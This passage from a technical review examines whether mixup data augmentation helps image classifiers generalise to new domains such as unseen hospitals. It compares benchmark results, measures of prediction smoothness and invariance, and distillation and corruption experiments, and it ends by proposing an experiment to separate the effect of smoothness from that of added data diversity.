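Aminbeidokhti and colleagues did not include mixup in this comparison, so how it ranks against current methods is uncertain. The strongest methods in the table all work on the network's parameters or combine several networks, while mixup changes only the training data, so a team could use both. FGMix's results with weight averaging suggest that the gains can add up. For ordinary mixup, the nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a transformer pretrained on 14 million images. Mixup changed its scores by −0.4 to +2.3 points across the five datasets, and the largest gain had a standard deviation of over 2 points. That transformer is much smaller than today's pathology foundation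 models, and none of these benchmarks tested mixup on such a model.

### How far four domains can generalise

Benchmark averages come from very few domains. Most DomainBed datasets have three source domains and one held-out domain, so mixup can interpolate only between three pairs of domains or among all three at once. Interpolation might work better with fifty hospitals as source domains, because a new hospital would be more likely to resemble a mixture of them. A benchmark with three source domains cannot test this.

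Adding more source domains can also reduce accuracy. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) added source domains one after another under a fixed training budget, and accuracy on the unseen domain rose at first and then fell. They attribute the drop to methods that force features to match across all domains, and so discard information that is useful in only some of them. For example, such a method would lose a tissue pattern that scanners at ten hospitals capture well and scanners at two others blur. Mixing same-class examples across every pair of domains also pushes a model towards matching features, though less strictly.

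The datasets are also unlike most real problems. All the benchmarks above use images, and most of their shifts are between artistic styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that this was realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could collect and label some. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test. Camelyon17 does this, but it has only one test hospital, and a single method's scores there can differ by many points between runs.

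## Measurements on trained models: smoothness, invariance and corrupted inputs

If a model trained with mixup scores better at a new hospital, the gain could come from smoother predictions, from the extra images that blending creates or from resampling. To find out whether smoothness is responsible, researchers have to measure it in the trained models and check whether smoother models do better on new domains.

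### Measuring smoothness between examples

Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained with and without mixup on blends of CIFAR-10 images. They measured how often a network assigned a blend to a class belonging to neither parent image, and the length of the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. Mixup lowered both, but the image pairs came from a single dataset, so these results do not show what happens between domains.

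A stricter measure compares the predictions with a straight line. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes plotting a network's raw scores against the mixing weight and checking that they change roughly linearly. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, use probabilities instead of raw scores and reduce the comparison to one number:

deviation = KL( λp(xᵢ) + (1 − λ)p(xⱼ) ‖ p(x̃) )

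Here p(x) lists the model's class probabilities for image x, and x̃ is the blend. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. For example, if a model gives a tumour patch from hospital A a tumour probability of 90% and a normal patch from hospital B 10%, the straight line between these predictions is at 50% halfway. The deviation is 0 if the model predicts 50% for the halfway blend, 0.51 if it predicts 90%, and 1.61 if it predicts 99%.

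This measure cannot detect a linear dependence on the domain. Suppose a model gives a tumour patch a 95% probability of tumour with hospital A's stain and 55% with hospital B's, and the probability changes linearly between them. The deviation is zero, although the stain has a large effect on the prediction. A test of invariance, which measures whether the output stays the same across domains, can detect this kind of error.

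Diaz-Rodriguez also suggests testing networks on data with wrong labels, since a model whose predictions change gradually between examples should memorise those labels less easily. Zhang and colleagues had run this experiment in 2017, replacing half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. The ERM network eventually fitted nearly all of the corrupted labels, with an error of 0.64% on them, and misclassified 44.6% of test images. With mixup at α = 32, the network failed to fit 86% of the corrupted labels, and its test error was 12.7%. However, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training without blending examples, also prevented most of the memorisation and had a test error of 15.5%. Resistance to wrong labels is therefore weak evidence that mixup works through smoothness.

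### Do smoother models do better on new domains?

The largest body of evidence on this comes from models not selected for their use of mixup. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, examined 3,222 image and text classifiers that differed in settings such as depth, dropout and batch size. For each test input, they made ten altered copies and recorded how many received the model's most common prediction. A model that gives nine of the ten copies the same class has a smoothness of 0.9 at that input. Calculating smoothness requires no labels, so a team could do it on unlabelled slides from the fourth hospital.

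On images, they altered the copies with RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotation and colour shifts. They then ranked the models by smoothness and by accuracy on a domain absent from training. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.75, so the smoother model was also the more accurate one in about seven of every eight pairs.

The text results were similar. The two tasks were predicting star ratings for Amazon reviews, with product categories as domains, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with genres of English as domains. For RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, the correlation was 0.83 on the reviews and up to 0.79 on the sentence pairs. For small convolutional networks trained from scratch, it was 0.68 and 0.58.

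The correlation depended on how the copies were altered. On images, it was only 0.20 with flips and crops. For RoBERTa on sentence pairs from clinical notes, which are far from anything in training, it was 0.46 to 0.54 with three careful ways of rewriting text, but 0.01 with random word replacement. For the hospital team, steadiness under stain changes would probably be more informative than steadiness under flips.

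These correlations do not show that smoothness causes accuracy. In the RoBERTa experiments, where the correlations were highest, Ng and colleagues gave some models wrong training labels to widen the range of accuracies. They note that this also makes models less smooth. Wrong labels could therefore lower both smoothness and accuracy without either affecting the other. Also, the measure covers the neighbourhood of each test input, whereas mixup smooths predictions between training examples.

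### Mixup in knowledge distillation

Medina and colleagues connected linearity to performance on corrupted images by measuring both in networks trained on blends. They used knowledge distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher).

The four teachers started from ImageNet weights and trained further on the target data without mixup. The student was a small MobileNet with about 2.6 million parameters. Each training step blended two images with a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, passed the blend through both networks, and moved the student's output towards the teacher's. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the loss did not include the labels.

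All the teachers deviated most from a straight line on half-and-half blends, and the students deviated less than their teachers at every mixing weight. The next table gives the teacher's peak deviation, the largest reduction in the student, and the student's accuracy. The last column gives the gain over a baseline student, averaged over six kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity.

| Teacher | Teacher's peak deviation | Reduction in student | Student's accuracy, clean images (%) | Average gain, corrupted images (points) |
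|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 3.65 | 0.48 | 86.3 | 8.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.05 | 0.28 | 85.8 | 8.4 |
| ResNet152V2 | 4.68 | 0.83 | 84.1 | 6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 3.10 | 0.26 | 81.1 | 3.1 |

The students were more linear than their teachers but still far from linear. Their deviation from linearity was 7% to 18% lower than the teachers', at roughly 2.8 to 3.9. A model would score 3.9 on an even blend of two confidently classified images if it gave one image's class a probability of 90% and the other's about 0.01%.

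Medina and colleagues attribute the extra linearity to training on blends. This is doubtful for CIFAR-100, because their loss there contains no mixed labels, and a student that matched its teacher perfectly would deviate from linearity exactly as much as the teacher does. The small student may be unable to copy the sharpest changes in the teacher's output. Measuring the linearity of a student distilled without mixup would have tested this, but they report only that student's accuracy and calibration.

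They also state that the gains on corrupted images follow the same ranking as the gains in linearity, but in the table the student of ResNet152V2 gained the most linearity and came third on corrupted images. The gains on corrupted images instead follow the students' accuracy on clean images. The baseline scored 81.05% on clean images, and subtracting each student's lead over that score from its gain on corrupted images leaves 3.7, 3.6, 3.0 and 3.0 points. Most of the difference between the students therefore reflects their accuracy on clean images, and the remainder hardly varies with linearity.

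Medina and colleagues also describe the baseline inconsistently, in one place as a student trained with mixup but no teacher, and in another as a student trained without mixup. Its accuracy matches that of the mixup version. If the baseline did use mixup, the gains measure the effect of adding a teacher, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of mixup.

### Which corruptions resemble a blend

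The results for individual corruptions are more informative than their average. The table gives each student's gain over the baseline in percentage points, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | ConvNeXt-Large | ViT-B/16 | ResNet152V2 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 19.1 | 14.5 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Fog | 10.9 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Motion blur | 11.0 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
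| JPEG compression | 4.2 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.8 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Pixelation | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.5 | −4.7 |

The gain was largest on low-contrast images for three of the four teachers. The ConvNeXt-Tiny teacher gives the fairest comparison because its student was no better than the baseline on clean images. At the highest severity of low contrast, that student scored 51.3% and the baseline scored 26.9%.

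There is a good reason why contrast might resemble mixup. Lowering the contrast of an image moves every pixel towards the image's average brightness m:

x′ = c·x + (1 − c)·m

Lowering an image's contrast means taking a weighted average of the image and a plain grey one. Carratino and colleagues showed that mixup also shrinks images towards the average training image, which is usually close to a grey blur, so it trains the network on faded images. Fog is similar because it lays a pale haze over the picture.

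Pixelation replaces small blocks of the image with single colours. At the mildest level, all four students matched or beat the baseline. At the second most severe level, the baseline scored 40.0% and the students scored 30.1% to 37.8%. At the most severe level, the baseline scored 19.5% and the students scored 14.1% to 18.2%. Medina and colleagues suggest that training on smooth blends makes a network rely on the overall layout of a picture, which heavy pixelation destroys. That may be right, but they did not test it. The scores for the students of ConvNeXt-Large and ViT-B/16 are identical at four of the five severities, so one set is probably a copying error.

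The division into smooth and rough corruptions doesn't fit all the results. The student of ResNet152V2 gained most on Gaussian noise, even though it looks nothing like a blend of two photographs. Motion blur and pixelation both average neighbouring pixels, but only pixelation caused losses.

For the hospital team, these results suggest that mixup is more likely to help with a faded stain than with a scanner of much lower resolution. This is an extrapolation, because CIFAR-100 is a single domain and mixup did not blend images from different sources.

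### Steady predictions and accuracy on corrupted photographs

*NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of mixup on ImageNet and measured how steady the resulting models' predictions were. Its own method extends Noisy Feature Mixup by also training on copies of the images heavily altered with AugMix, and by penalising differences between the predictions for the original and altered versions.

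They tested ResNet-50 networks on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, and on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-R is a real change of domain because it contains drawings, origami and other renditions. ImageNet-P contains sequences of frames that change slightly from one to the next. The flip rate measures how often the predicted class changes along a sequence, as a percentage of the rate for AlexNet, an early image network. The other columns give accuracy in per cent.

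| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Flip rate, ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.1 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 58.0 |
| Adversarial training | 63.9 | 32.1 | 38.9 | 33.3 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 41.0 | 34.8 | 58.6 |
| Manifold Mixup | 76.7 | 43.9 | 39.7 | 56.0 |
| Mixup | 77.5 | 46.2 | 39.6 | 56.4 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 41.0 | 37.6 |
| NoisyMix | 77.6 | 52.3 | 45.7 | 28.5 |

Mixup raised accuracy by 7.0 points on corrupted photographs and 3.4 on renditions, but it barely changed the flip rate. Without the noise sequences, its flip rate was slightly worse than ERM's. More stable predictions under small input changes therefore cannot explain most of mixup's gain here. Adversarial training made predictions much more stable but lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs by 7.1 points. Some of that loss reflects its much lower accuracy on clean images.

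NoisyMix had the best results on all three variants, but mixing accounts for only part of its lead. Erichson and colleagues added its components separately to a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested it on corrupted images. Mixing features alone raised accuracy by 5.8 points, mixing with noise raised it by 11.3, and the altered copies alone, which added the most varied images, raised it by 16.6. The full method raised it by 24.5 points.

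These results are for 2022 methods on networks trained only on ImageNet. They do not include networks pretrained on larger datasets, so they do not show whether NoisyMix would improve current models.

### Predicting the domain from the output

The hospital team cares more about whether a model's output depends on the domain than about whether it changes linearly. The tests so far do not measure that dependence, but Yao and colleagues measured it in two ways for LISA, their selective form of mixup.

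One measure of invariance is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained to predict the domain from the model's raw output scores. High accuracy means the scores still contain information about the domain. The other is the KL divergence between the score distributions of different domains within each class. Lower values mean more invariance on both measures.

| Dataset | Domain predicted correctly (%): ERM | Vanilla mixup | LISA | Divergence between domains: ERM | Vanilla mixup | LISA |
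|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 82.9 | 92.3 | 58.4 | 6.29 | 4.74 | 0.57 |
| Waterbirds | 95.0 | 94.5 | 90.3 | 1.89 | 2.91 | 0.13 |
| Camelyon17 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 45.2 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| MetaShift | 68.0 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

LISA was the most invariant of the three on every dataset. Vanilla mixup made the domain easier to predict on three of the four datasets, most clearly on Coloured MNIST, where the domain is the colour of the digit. One likely reason is that random blends keep the association between colour and label, so the network can fit the mixed labels by making its output follow the colour. Vanilla mixup also increased the divergence between the hidden features of red and green digits to 2.6 times that of ERM, while LISA reduced it to a quarter of ERM's.

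On Coloured MNIST and Camelyon17, vanilla mixup made the domain easier to predict but reduced the divergence. The two measures differ because domain prediction does not hold the class fixed. On Waterbirds, guessing the background from the bird's class alone (waterbird or landbird) would be correct for 94.99% of the training photos, which is exactly ERM's score on domain prediction. A good bird classifier would therefore do badly on this test even if it ignored the background, so the divergence is the better guide there.

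More invariant methods were also not reliably more accurate at a new hospital. Yao and colleagues ran the same measurement on Camelyon17 with IRM and two related methods, IB-IRM and V-REx. The hospital could be identified from IRM's output slightly less often than from ERM's (48.0%), but IRM was less accurate at the test hospital (64.2% against 70.3%). The hospital could be identified most often from V-REx's output (61.4%), and V-REx had an accuracy of 71.5%. Apart from LISA, the methods whose outputs identified the hospital more often were more accurate. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs, so this order may be chance, but the results don't support the idea that hiding the hospital is enough to make a model accurate at a new one.

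### An experiment to separate smoothness from data diversity

In these measurements, smoother predictions are only loosely linked to better results on new domains. Smoother models tend to be more accurate, but mixup's accuracy gains did not track its gains in linearity or steadiness. Blending both adds new images and smooths predictions, and none of these studies varied one while holding the other fixed. An experiment on the tissue patches could vary them separately using five training methods.

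1. Ordinary training on the real patches.
2. Training on the same pairs as mixup without blending them, the control for resampling that Teney and colleagues used.
3. Cross-domain mixup.
4. Training on the real patches with an added smoothness penalty, which smooths the predictions without adding any images.
5. Training on the same blends as mixup, but with the label of whichever patch has the larger weight. This adds the same images but favours an abrupt change halfway between them.

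The fifth method differs from mixup only when the two patches have different classes. For same-class pairs, a better control would blend patches from the same hospital, which creates new images without mixing hospitals.

The team would then measure how far each model's predictions deviate from a straight line between held-out pairs of images from different hospitals, and adjust the penalty in the fourth method until that method's deviation matched mixup's. If smoothness explains mixup's performance, the third and fourth methods should do equally well at a new hospital. If the extra images explain it, the fifth should match mixup even though its predictions are less smooth.

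Two earlier results are relevant to this design, though neither involved a domain shift. Carratino and colleagues succeeded with an approximate penalty, which favours smoothness. Zou, Cao and colleagues saw gains with mismatched weights, which suggests that exact linearity is unnecessary.

Diaz-Rodriguez recommends varying the setting that should strengthen an effect and adding a control that should show none. Here, the setting would be α, and the control would be a hospital whose stain is darker than any in training. If mixup helped as much there as at a hospital with an intermediate stain, interpolation between the hospitals could not explain the benefit. The models should also be compared at similar accuracy on the known hospitals, because the distillation results show that a general improvement can easily look like robustness.

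The experiment would need many training runs. If accuracy varied between runs as much as ERM's did on Camelyon17, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, each method would need about 37 runs before a 3-point difference between them reached twice its standard error. The experiment would also need several new hospitals, some with stains between those in the training data and some with stains outside that range.
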